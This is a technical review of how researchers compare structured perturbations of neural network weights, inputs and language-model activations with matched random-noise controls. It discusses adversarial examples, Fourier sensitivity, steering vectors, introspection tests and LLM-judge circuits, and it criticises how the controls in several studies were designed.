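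### Measurements along weight directions

*Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (Raghavan, Li and Thomson, 2020) measures the difference in two image classifiers, using the squared change in the network's output instead of the loss. For a small weight change δ, this is δᵀJᵀJδ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. JᵀJ replaces the Hessian, so a random change again has an effect proportional to the average eigenvalue. The paper counts a direction as vulnerable if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.001. Fewer than one direction in 1,000 was vulnerable in the smaller network, and fewer than one in 10,000 in the larger.

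The smaller network classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Raghavan and colleagues changed its weights along 1,000 random directions, by a length of 1 each time, and accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 97.6%. A change of the same length along the vulnerable eigenvectors reduced it to 70%. The larger network, VGG-11, was 91% accurate on small colour photographs in ten classes. Random changes left its accuracy between 88% and 91%, while a change along the vulnerable eigenvectors reduced it to 13%, close to guessing, with most images classified as automobiles. The vulnerable eigenvectors come from the network's own derivatives, so these results show how much harm a deliberately chosen change can do at this length, and a pattern chosen for another reason could do much less.

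Language models with billions of weights show an even sharper contrast. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three such models along random directions and scored them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed. When the researchers instead used gradient descent to search for the worst direction at the same norm, every model lost all the tested abilities at the smallest distance they tried.

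They plotted only one random direction per model because different draws gave nearly identical curves. They also ran a statistical test on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave its safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. Part of this flatness comes from the scoring, which marks every answer as right or wrong. The curves were smooth when scores were based on the probabilities the model assigns. But the flat region is not only an artefact of this rounding, because the wording of the answers often changed within it while the final answers stayed correct.

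Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested directions produced by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data), rescaling each to the same norm as the noise. The direction from the developers' own fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B did about as little harm as noise. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions produced a direction with a narrower safe range. Ten steps of training on harmful requests produced a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while the other scores held up. A structured change can therefore damage one score much more than noise does without doing more damage to another.

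### When the structured change is the milder one

Noise can also do more damage than another perturbation of equal power. Suppose a researcher multiplies a weight vector w by 0.75. This changes w by −0.25w, which has length 0.25‖w‖, and leaves its direction the same. Noise of equal power also has length 0.25‖w‖, but it is almost perpendicular to w if w has many entries. Adding the noise makes w √(1 + 0.25²) ≈ 1.03 times as long and turns it by arctan 0.25 ≈ 14°.

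Many networks contain layers that cancel a change in the scale of their input. LayerNorm, a normalisation layer, subtracts the mean μ of a vector of activations, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies learned multipliers and offsets. If the layer before it computes a = Wx, multiplying W by 0.75 also multiplies a, μ and σ by 0.75. The normalised value is then (0.75a − 0.75μ)/(0.75σ) = (a − μ)/σ, the same as before except for the effect of a tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero. RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, cancels the factor in the same way.

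Noise changes the relative sizes of the activations, which normalisation can't undo, and the errors accumulate over layers. In a plain stack of ten linear layers with random-looking weights, independent noise at this level in every layer would rotate the final activations by about 42°. Scaling all ten weight matrices by 0.75 would not rotate them at all if a normalisation layer followed each linear layer.

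Real networks tolerate scaling less well than this. Some layers add an offset after multiplying by W, and unless the researcher scales the offset too, the cancellation is only approximate. The multipliers inside a normalisation layer act after the division, so scaling them shrinks the output. Most modern networks also add each layer's output to its input, and if the output shrinks by a quarter while the input doesn't, their sum changes direction. An attention layer combines information from different positions in the input. It multiplies two sets of weights together to compute scores that set how much each position counts. Scaling both sets by 0.75 scales the scores by 0.56 and makes the model attend more evenly to all positions.

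### Direction and length in Pythia

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made the same comparison for activations, using Pythia, a family of open language models. Their main model has 410 million parameters and activation vectors with 1,024 entries. They perturbed an activation vector h in two ways, both of which move it by a chosen distance δ. The first multiplies h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random, which changes only its length. The second rotates h towards a random perpendicular direction, far enough to move it by δ, which changes only its direction. For a vector of length 20 and a δ of 5, the first multiplies by 0.75 or 1.25 and the second rotates by about 14°, close to the example with weights.

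They perturbed every word of a text in eight middle layers and measured next-word prediction loss across 281 sentences. The loss started at 4.107. With δ = 1, rotation raised it by 0.368 and rescaling by 0.009. The gap narrowed at larger distances as both kinds of damage approached a ceiling.

On a grammar test, by contrast, rescaling did more harm than rotation at every distance reported. The test used 200 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and the unperturbed model assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence in 89.5% of them.

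| Distance δ | Loss rise from rescaling | Loss rise from rotation | Grammar accuracy lost to rescaling (points) | Grammar accuracy lost to rotation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 | 22.1 |

Even when the model, layers and distance are fixed, which perturbation does more damage depends on what the researcher measures. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the length of an activation vector carries information about a word's position in the sentence's grammatical structure. This can be at most a small part of the explanation, because the correlation between length and depth in the parse tree was only 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variance. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, and rotation reduced it to 0.126.

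To trace the damage, the researchers saved the outputs of the attention layers from an unperturbed run and inserted them into a perturbed one. This removed 28.4% of the extra loss from rotation and 15.2% of that from rescaling. Doing the same with LayerNorm outputs removed 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. Most of the damage therefore took some other route. The two changes were also equal in size only where they were applied, and they then grew at different rates. At δ = 5, both started with a length of 5, but by the last layer the rotated activations were 123.8 away from their original values and the rescaled ones 38.9.

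The loss results were similar in a larger Pythia model and in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, they reversed at small distances, and rescaling was about five times as harmful as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation causes the difference. But RMSNorm also cancels a change of scale, so this doesn't obviously explain the reversal, and the models differ in other ways. They used only five seeds, though the differences were large. They also caution that perturbations of equal Euclidean distance may not be comparable.

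### Large changes with no effect

Some perturbations have no effect at any size. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a linear layer that computes Ax, with n inputs and m outputs. If n is greater than m, the layer maps many different inputs to the same output. For example, if a layer only adds two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the sum unchanged, as would 5,000 in place of 5. In general, the perturbations δ with Aδ = 0 form a subspace of at least n − m dimensions. Adding any of them to the input leaves the layer's output, and therefore the whole network's output, unchanged.

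Any perturbation to a linear layer's input splits into a part inside the layer's null space, which has no effect on the output, and a part perpendicular to it, which causes the entire change. If the layer has 3,000 inputs and 1,000 independent outputs, an average of two-thirds of the power of white noise falls in the null space. A structured perturbation of the same total power could lie entirely in either part.

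Nonlinear layers can make further changes harmless, depending on the input. A ReLU layer, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so lowering a value that is already negative has no effect. If a linear layer has as many independent outputs as inputs, every change to its input alters its output, though some alter it very little. The least harmful direction is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue.

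Chen, Li and colleagues measured how far perturbations of several sizes moved the outputs of ResNet-50, an image classifier. At the smallest size, the root-mean-square change in the output was 6.2 for an adversarial perturbation, 0.12 for Gaussian noise, 0.0003 for the least harmful direction, and zero up to rounding error for a perturbation from the harmless subspace. When they increased the size 32-fold, Gaussian noise moved the outputs by 5.0, nearly as far as the smallest adversarial perturbation had, while the least harmful direction moved them by 0.01.

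Another test used harmless perturbations to hide the content of images from human viewers. These perturbations did not change accuracy, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it by 32.46%. The harmless perturbations distorted the images more than the noise did by one of two measures of visual similarity, and less by the other.

### How low the bar is

In the 224 by 224 image, a structured perturbation shifts a linear score ten times as far as typical white noise if its cosine with w is 10/388, or 0.026. Such a perturbation is at 88.5° to w, the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive, so it is nearly perpendicular to w and has less than 0.1% of its power along it. It would still shift the score farther than the noise in almost every comparison.

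A perturbation only has to resemble w broadly to have such a cosine. Suppose the classifier responds only to coarse patterns, which make up 1% of the image's dimensions, about 1,500. A random coarse pattern then has a typical cosine of 1/√1,500 with w, which is again 0.026. Any coarse perturbation, such as a ring, a cloud or a shadow, would typically beat white noise tenfold. Using spectrally shaped noise as the control removes this advantage, and covariance-matched noise does something similar for activations. Adversarial attacks have a still larger advantage over white noise because they search for a good direction, so beating it is weak evidence of how well they work.

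If a perturbation does less harm than matched noise, that is equally weak evidence that the model is robust. The perturbation may lie in a harmless subspace, or later layers may cancel its effect, as they do with scaling. Cancellation is a particular concern for SGC, which is almost pure scaling.

A researcher can increase the noise until it does as much damage as the structured perturbation, then divide the noise's length by the structured perturbation's. This ratio is more informative than a comparison of damage at equal length. For a linear score, it equals the structured perturbation's cosine with w multiplied by √d. A ratio of 10 in the image example is therefore well above the 1 expected of white noise and far below the maximum of 388.

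## What have matched controls shown for perturbed inputs?

Optimised changes to an image moved the output of two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, roughly 40 to 50 times as far as random changes of the same length. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* to find out how coarsely a network's inputs can be rounded. They attacked 16,500 photographs, 20 from each of 825 classes, with DeepFool. This attack treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps towards the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. They then changed each photograph by the same length in a random direction.

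The measure κ divides the relative change in the output by the relative change in the input, κ = (‖δy‖/‖y‖)/(‖δx‖/‖x‖), where x is the image and y is the list of class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. With a κ of 100, changing the image by 0.1% changes the scores by 10%. Under DeepFool, the mean κ was 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19. Under random perturbations, it was less than 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19. The lowest κ that DeepFool produced on any photograph was 12 for AlexNet and 16 for VGG-19, well above the random means.

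For a single linear score, the ratio could reach √d, about 390 for images of this size. The measured ratios are smaller partly because κ covers every class score, and a random change that barely moves any one score still moves all of them a little. If a network responded equally to m perpendicular directions and to no others, the ratio would be √(d/m). Under that assumption, the measured ratios give an m of about 60 for AlexNet and 100 for VGG-19. These rough figures are probably too high, because DeepFool searches for the shortest route to another label, not the largest change in output.

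The formula that Maheshwari and colleagues use for the number of bits an input needs, ⌈log₂ κ⌉ + 1, gives 8 bits at the mean κ under DeepFool but only 2 or 3 at the mean under random noise. Rounding errors are not chosen by an adversary, so the smaller figure is probably more accurate for ordinary use. But Maheshwari and colleagues report only the amplification for random changes, not how many labels changed.

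### A search against fifty random trials

Roy and colleagues attacked neural operators that take 102 inputs, which are the velocity and temperature at the heat exchanger's inlet and the heat flux at 100 points along its wall. The attack replaces 1, 3, 5 or 10 of these inputs with values within one standard deviation of the training mean, and it succeeds if the predicted pressure and velocity fields change by more than 30%. It finds replacements by differential evolution, a search that recombines a population of candidate changes and keeps those that do more damage. The control made 50 random changes to each of 310 test samples, replacing the same number of inputs with values from the same range.

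| Model | Random, 3 inputs | Search, 3 inputs | Random, 10 inputs | Search, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0.3% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 0.0% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 62.3% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.9% | 25.2% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.0% | 94.5% | 8.7% | 100% |

The random success rates all correspond to whole numbers of samples (1.0% is 3 of 310), so a sample apparently counted as a success if any of its 50 trials worked. For S-DeepONet with three inputs, this means roughly one random change in 5,000 broke the model. The search could try about 18,000 changes per sample, with a population of 120 and up to 150 generations. If all samples were equally vulnerable, 18,000 random tries would usually include a few successes too. Three successes are too few to establish that rate, but the gap between 1.0% and 94.5% reflects the number of tries as well as the quality of the search.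 The control does show that harmful changes are rare among random ones, but a random search with the same budget would have been a fairer comparison.

The control is also equally likely to change any input, while the damage comes from a few of them. When the search could change only one input, every successful attack on three of the four models altered the inlet velocity or temperature. In 37% of samples, none of the fifty random trials changes either of these inputs. A control that changed the same inputs as the search but randomized their values would show whether the models are fragile to particular values or to almost any error in those two sensors.

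The control also does not match the attacks in norm. The attacks on S-DeepONet concentrate on the last few points of the heat-flux profile. The profile is half a sine wave, so the flux there is close to zero, about two standard deviations below the profile's mean. Any permitted replacement therefore moves an end point by at least one standard deviation and possibly three, usually more than it would move a point in the middle. It also adds heat where the training data had almost none, so it is hard to accept Roy and colleagues' claim that all the perturbed inputs stay within the training distribution.

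The models' derivatives provide better evidence of structure. For each input i, Roy and colleagues computed the sensitivity sᵢ, the length of the change in the output per unit change in that input. They summarised the concentration of these sensitivities as d_eff = (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ², which is 1 if a single input matters and 102 if all matter equally. It was 4.35 for S-DeepONet, and the correlation between the sensitivities and how often the search chose each input was 0.99. But concentration alone doesn't predict how easily a model breaks, since POD-DeepONet had a d_eff of 1.02 and was much harder to break. Roy and colleagues attribute this to its low overall sensitivity and to an output stage that can only combine 32 fixed patterns for each field.

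### Equal power at different frequencies

With more optimisation, a search can always find perturbations that do more damage than random noise, so it is also useful to compare unoptimised perturbations. A Fourier sensitivity map compares them by frequency. The researcher adds a wave of a single frequency to every test image, records the error rate, and repeats this for each frequency, keeping the wave's L2 norm the same throughout. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) introduced these maps to robustness research.

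For small perturbations, the map follows from g, the gradient of a score with respect to the input. A change δ shifts the score by approximately g·δ. If δ is a wave of fixed length, the shift is proportional to the strength of that wave in g, multiplied by the cosine of their phase difference. The expected squared effect of white noise is the average over the whole map, so a network can tolerate white noise well and still fail badly at a few frequencies.

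Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, turned this into a measure that needs no added waves by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient itself. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but that these depend on the data set, the training method and the architecture, so a map describes only one trained network. Matched noise shaped to one spectrum may therefore be harsher than white noise for one network and milder for another. Adding a penalty during training changed the sensitivities and improved accuracy on robustness tests.

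Gabor noise is a random pattern that harms a model's performance because of its spectrum. A program scatters points at random over an image, places an identical patch of stripes that fades toward its edges on each point, and adds the patches together. This produces a wavy texture with a single orientation and stripe width. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) generated 1,000 such patterns with randomly drawn settings and added each to 5,000 photographs. They changed no value in an image by more than 12 on a scale of 256 levels. Their baseline was 1,000 patterns that changed every value by +12 or −12 at random.

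The median Gabor pattern changed the label of 55.5% of images on VGG-19, compared with 21.0% for the median random pattern. The figures were 46.8% and 25.8% on ResNet-50, and 34.9% and 13.2% on Inception v3. Co and colleagues matched the patterns on the largest change to any entry, not on power. The Gabor patterns changed more labels even though they had only about half the power, since they varied smoothly between −12 and 12 while the random patterns changed every entry by the full 12, the most the limit allows.

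The baseline is close to white noise, so comparing the stripes with it can't show whether their spectrum or their position changes the labels. The random draws separate these two effects fairly well. Half of the patterns changed between 49.3% and 61.5% of labels on VGG-19, although nobody had fitted them to the networks or the images. Since so many random placements work, the exact placement of the stripes can't matter much. Randomising the phases of a Gabor pattern would probably just produce another pattern of the same kind. Co and colleagues suggest that the stripes excite similar-looking filters in the first layers, but they did not test this directly.

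ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to the random baseline but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so which of the two is more robust depends on the noise. Both are convolutional classifiers from the mid-2010s, whereas many current multimodal models split an image into patches and process these with attention layers. Since the ranking of even two similar networks can change with the noise, the percentages are a poor guide to how such multimodal models would behave.

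### Noise inside an image's own subspace

Noise of equal power can also differ in how it relates to the image it is added to. A singular value decomposition treats a greyscale image as a matrix of brightness values and writes it as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column profile multiplied by a row profile, and its singular value is its strength. A few patterns usually hold most of an image's power, but independent noise at every pixel adds power to many patterns that the image barely contains.

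In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) predict that noise that introduces new patterns will harm networks with batch normalisation more than noise that only changes the strengths of existing patterns. Batch normalisation layers rescale each feature by its size across a batch of examples. The researchers prove that in a deep network with these layers, two inputs can be exponentially close while their outputs remain a fixed distance apart, even if no weight matrix lengthens any vector. In their construction, one input lacks a direction completely and the other has a very small component along it, which the normalisation layers keep enlarging.

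To test the prediction, they compared four kinds of noise:

- independent noise at every pixel;
- noise in the singular values alone, which keeps the image within its own subspace;
- one random offset for each row;
- one random offset for each column.

Singular-value noise harmed accuracy and confidence less than independent pixel noise did on all three datasets. The networks were a ResNet56 trained on small colour photographs and simpler networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. For the 28 by 28 images, every draw was rescaled to a norm of exactly 28σ before the pixels were clipped.

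Size alone can't explain that difference, and the rank of the image doesn't fully explain it. Row and column offsets also tended to cause early failures, even though they hardly raised the effective rank of the images and often lowered it. Introducing even one pattern that the image lacks may be enough to cause early failure.

The location of the noise may also explain the result for the digits. A digit has blank margins, and if a row of the matrix is zero, every pattern with a nonzero singular value is zero in that row too. Singular-value noise therefore leaves the margins blank, while the other three kinds fill them with values that did not occur in the training data. Restricting the pixel noise to the rows and columns that the digit occupies would remove this difference. Most photographs have no such margins, so the location of the noise does not explain the result for ResNet56.

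It is also unclear whether less harm means better behaviour. In one example from Soleymani and colleagues, strong singular-value noise makes a 5 look more like an 8 to a human viewer, and the network still classifies it as a 5 with high confidence. Keeping the original label counts as robustness in their test, but the network may be insensitive to a change that should affect its output.

The connection to the theorem is less direct than the connection to the images. The theorem concerns a matrix with one row for each example in a batch, whereas the experiments concern the rank of a single image. After training, batch normalisation also usually applies stored averages instead of rescaling according to the current batch. In the researchers' own simulations, constructed pairs of inputs separated exponentially with depth, but random nearby pairs did not. However, networks without batch normalisation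 declined more gradually as the noise grew, which suggests that the layer contributes to the fragility in some way.

### Do errors in noise imply adversarial examples?

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford and colleagues argued that failures under optimised and random perturbations are closely linked, although the large gap between the two has looked like evidence of different kinds of failure. They argued that small adversarial distances follow from the error rate in Gaussian noise.

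The argument is simplest for a flat boundary at distance r from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each entry crosses the boundary if its component perpendicular to the boundary exceeds r. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. The error rate is therefore p = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives r = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p). The boundary is 2.33σ away if the error rate is 1%, and 4.75σ away if it is one in a million.

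The noise has a length of about σ√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a σ of 0.1, this is 38.8, but the boundary for a 1% error rate is only 0.233 away. An attacker can thus succeed with a perturbation 167 times shorter than noise that causes an error only 1% of the time. The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10^32,690, which no test could verify, for the boundary to be as far away as the noise typically reaches. On this view, the classifier's occasional errors in noise are enough to explain the gap.

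For boundaries of other shapes, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives part of the result. If errors make up a share p of the noise distribution, with p below one half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for robustness. But the inequality doesn't limit how far the clean image can be from an error. If errors began only outside a large sphere around the clean image, some noise could cross the sphere while the clean image stayed far from every error. Extending the argument to clean images therefore depends on boundaries being nearly flat in practice. Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues support this for random subspaces but did not cover single random directions.

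If a model often makes errors on noisy copies of an image, there is an error near that image. But errors can be rare in noise even when one is nearby, because a thin region of errors could lie right beside the image and take up almost none of the noise distribution.

The digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues provide a rough check of the formula. Their adversarial changes had a length of about 1.7. If that was the distance to a flat boundary, noise with a σ of 0.06 should almost never push an image across it, and such noise did cause very few extra errors. At a σ of 1, the formula predicts an error rate of 4.5% for one boundary and at most 40% for nine boundaries at the same distance, one for each wrong digit, but the measured rate was 49%. Noise at that level moves the image 28 units, and a boundary is unlikely to stay flat over that distance, so the formula is more trustworthy when the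 error rate is low.

If the argument is right, training on noise should push adversarial examples further away. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that such training gave almost no protection, because the push can be small. Cutting the error rate in noise from one in a thousand to one in a million moves a flat boundary only from 3.1σ to 4.8σ away. Their random ±ε noise affects a linear score much like Gaussian noise with σ = ε, so the boundary would then be about 4.8ε away, well within reach of their attack, which has a length of 28ε on a 784-pixel digit.

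An average error rate could also mislead if a few fragile images accounted for all the errors. Ford and colleagues checked this on small colour photographs by estimating the error rate for each test image separately. Even in models trained on noise, most images had many errors around them, so the formula implies a nearby boundary for most images.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that adversarial errors differed from ordinary test errors in a controlled visual task where the true boundary between the classes was known. With almost unlimited training data, the test errors lay near that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only adversarial changes that resulted in images the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial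 errors disappeared. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors were again mostly near the true boundary. This supports a link between adversarial errors and errors in noise, but not between adversarial errors and mistakes on clean images. It also suggests that noise training can help much more than it did for Goodfellow and colleagues, at least in a controlled task with almost unlimited data.

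## What have they shown for activations inside language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each one. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total, called the residual stream, carries information from early layers to late ones. To perturb the stream after some layer, a researcher replaces the vector h at one token with h + α‖h‖v. The vector v has length 1 and usually comes from contrasting texts, and α sets the size of the perturbation relative to h. A large enough push in almost any direction can change the output, so a change alone is poor evidence that v represents what the researcher thinks it does. Replacing v with a random unit vector keeps the layer, token and length the same, but the direction is no longer chosen for its meaning. This control needs no extra data and only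 a line or two of code, which is probably why it became the usual one.

### Can a model locate a random vector?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether three language models can report a change to their own activations. Each prompt listed ten labelled tokens. The researchers added a concept vector at one token or at none, without changing the text, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". To make a concept vector, they took the activation for "Tell me about c.", where c is the concept, subtracted the average over many English words, and rescaled the result to length 1. For the control, they drew 200 random directions with each of three seeds and injected each direction at each of the ten positions in 30 prompts, for a total of 180,000 trials per model.

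| Model | Correct position, concept vector | Correct position, random vector | Any position named, random vector | Any position named, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.84% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.71% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.00% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The injections were three times as long as the original activations in Qwen, six times in LLaMA and five times in Gemma. Adding a perpendicular vector three times as long turns an activation by 72°, so little of the original direction survives. Even so, the models named a position no more often than with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of an injection, and that a general anomaly detector can't explain the reports.

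The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure. Zou and colleagues compare the random results with a chance level of 10%, which assumes that the model always names a position. It usually answers "none", so it is more informative to measure how often a named position is correct. The injections are spread evenly over ten positions, so this figure would be 10% if random vectors gave the model no information about location. It was 27% in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 0% in Gemma. The location of a random injection therefore affected the answers, although it rarely produced a correct one. The evidence is limited for Qwen and Gemma. Without any injection, only one of the 30 prompts drew a false report from Qwen and two from Gemma, and most of the reports under noise may come from the same few prompts.

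The selection process also favored the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and dose that made concept vectors easiest to locate, then kept the 300 concepts that the model located best out of a large vocabulary. They did not screen the random directions, so they compared the most successful concepts with average noise. Many of the other concepts would presumably have done much worse. A fairer control would screen thousands of random directions in the same way and test the best 300 on new prompts.

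Two further results make it unlikely that selection explains everything. Writing the concept word into the list, with no injection, led the model to the right position in at most 11% of trials, so an odd word alone isn't enough for the model to find the position. Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models locate well with ones they locate badly, at the same relative dose. In 32 middle-layer attention heads that influence whether the model reports any position, the easily located concepts changed the keys (the vectors these heads search through) only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as the others did, but the changes lined up 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly with the queries (the vectors the heads search with). Since both groups consist of real concepts, this comparison supports the role of direction without depending on noise.

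### Correcting a wrong answer

Hu and colleagues used random vectors as a control when testing a correction to the activations of Qwen3-32B. They studied 72 cases in which the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly in its original wording but wrongly after a rewording. In each case, they took the activation at the last token of the reworded prompt, after layer 54 of 64, and moved it halfway towards its value for the original question. For comparison, they also drew eight random vectors of the same length as this correction and eight more that were perpendicular to it.

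The correction towards the original rescued 51.4% of the failures. The random vectors rescued 2.78% (16 of 576 draws) and the perpendicular ones 1.56% (9 of 576). The margin, the score of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one, rose by 2.153 with the correction and hardly changed with the random vectors (0.013) or the perpendicular ones (−0.005). The correction beat the average random vector in 70 of the 72 cases, so size alone can't explain the repair.

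Hu and colleagues point out that their comparison of the correction with other meaningful directions still has a geometric confound. A step of fixed length reduces the distance to the original activation most when it points straight at that activation. If the distance is D, a step of 0.5D in that direction leaves 0.5D, while a perpendicular step of the same length leaves √(1 + 0.25) × D, or about 1.12D. The correction therefore ends less than half as far as the perpendicular step from a state known to give the right answer, and a different direction might have worked as well if it had ended equally close.

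To address this, Hu and colleagues ran another experiment on Gemma 4 31B, with corrections borrowed from other questions. If e is the unit vector from the failed activation towards its own original and u is a borrowed direction, the mirror image of u is 2(e·u)e − u. It has the same component along e as u, but the opposite perpendicular component. Steps of equal length along u and its mirror image therefore end at the same distance from the original activation. They applied each step at layer 38 and measured how far the activation at layer 45 was from its original value.

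The mirror images reduced that distance more than the borrowed directions did in 38 of 48 cases, but they didn't rescue more answers. Directions borrowed from other kinds of rewording succeeded in 5 of 96 trials and their mirror images in 3 of 96, and these trials reused the same 24 failures. The model is sensitive to direction even when distance is equal, but real corrections from other questions aren't especially good at stabilising it. The experiment can't show whether this is also true of a question's own correction, because the mirror image of e is e itself.

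Hu and colleagues also changed the direction of an existing error instead of adding a vector. They measured the difference in activations between the original and reworded questions after layer 54, and isolated the part perpendicular to the same difference two layers earlier. They then turned this part towards the corresponding direction from another rewording of the same question that had the opposite outcome. The control turned it through the same angle in a random direction. Across 44 questions, turning towards the direction from a successful rewording corrected 75% of failures, while random turns corrected about 39%. On rewordings that the model had answered correctly, turning towards the direction from a failed rewording caused an error in 34% of cases, while random turns did so in about 1%.

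Random noise rescued 3% of failures in one experiment and 39% in another, on the same model at the same layer. The likely reason is that adding a vector to an activation leaves the harmful part in place, whereas rotating the activation randomly moves it away from the harmful direction. On this test, breaking a correct answer required a particular direction, but about half of the repairs required only removing the harmful one. A researcher who compared the 75% with the first control would have wrongly credited the swapped direction with those repairs too.

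They later narrowed the intervention to the output of the attention layer in block 54 and tested it on new questions, with the answer options in four orders. Each question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random vectors repaired none in 148 draws, and corrections from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 in 148. Information about the letter may therefore explain a small part of the effect, which the random control alone would not have revealed. On an earlier set of reworded questions, most of which the model had answered correctly, the same type of intervention gave no clear average benefit.

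### Noise that lowers the ratings

Random vectors did almost nothing on average in Hu and colleagues' first experiment, but they had a strong effect in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that grade text. Feldhus and colleagues identified parts of a model that contribute both when it gives a rating from 1 to 5 and when it gives a verdict such as yes or no. At these parts, they added twice the average difference in activations between text that deserves a high rating and text that deserves a low one. They applied the vectors from one task to another to test whether a general direction for "good" exists.

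The control replaced the vector at every site with a random one of the same length, using ten seeds on Gemma-3-12B. The outcome was the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

| Vectors taken from | Applied to | No vectors | Real vectors | Ten random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Similarity of sentences | 3.44 | 4.61 | 1.80 to 2.21 |
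| Grammar | Logical consistency | 3.48 | 3.82 | 1.90 to 2.80 |

The real vectors raised the ratings and all 20 random runs lowered them, which shows that the rise depends on direction. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that noise of this size degrades judgement but doesn't steer it. But "degrades" may not be the right word. A model that had lost all ability to judge and gave every rating equal probability would have an expected rating of 3.0. The random vectors pushed the average well below that, so they biased the model towards low ratings, whether or not they also made it less accurate. A correlation with the correct ratings would be more useful than an average, which can't separate bias from lost accuracy.

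The bias also makes the control one-sided. Noise alone lowers ratings by about 0.7 to 1.6 points, so a vector that raises them is working against the generic effect, while a vector intended to lower them would need to do so by more than the noise does. For example, Feldhus and colleagues took vectors from yes-or-no verdicts on sentence similarity and applied them to ratings of the same task. The expected rating was 2.17 with the real vectors and 2.92 on average with the random ones. Taken alone, the drop would look like an effect of the vectors, but noise also lowers ratings, and they rightly count the result as a failure to steer.

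Their second control is harder to interpret. They trained a rotation of one attention head's activations so that the first coordinate captures the judgement, then swapped that coordinate between texts. This moved the average rating by 0.42 and 0.49 points on the two pairs of tasks, while the same swap under ten random rotations moved it by less than 0.01. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that any sufficiently large perturbation would shift the output. But a swap changes the activations only by the difference between the two texts' activations along the chosen coordinate. For a random coordinate out of n, this is typically 1/√n of the full difference's length. The random swaps therefore probably made much smaller changes than the trained one, so the gap in ratings would reflect the size of the change as well as its direction.

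They also switched off the shared judging parts completely and compared the loss of factual knowledge with the loss from switching off an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the same types. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48% with the judging parts off, and to about 20% with random parts off. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 79% to 18% with the judging parts off, and to about 56% with random parts off. This suggests that the judging parts are fairly separate from factual knowledge in Qwen but not in Gemma. However, switching off equal numbers of parts doesn't guarantee equal disturbance. The control also used only three random sets, and for the larger Qwen model their results on the clinical questions had a standard deviation of 31 points.

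### Six kinds of direction

All these experiments compare one vector with noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead compared individual directions with mixtures of those directions. They were testing a prediction about superposition, the idea that a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of others. A model that computes with these features needs to suppress this interference while still responding to real features. It should therefore react more to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to an equally large perturbation split between two.

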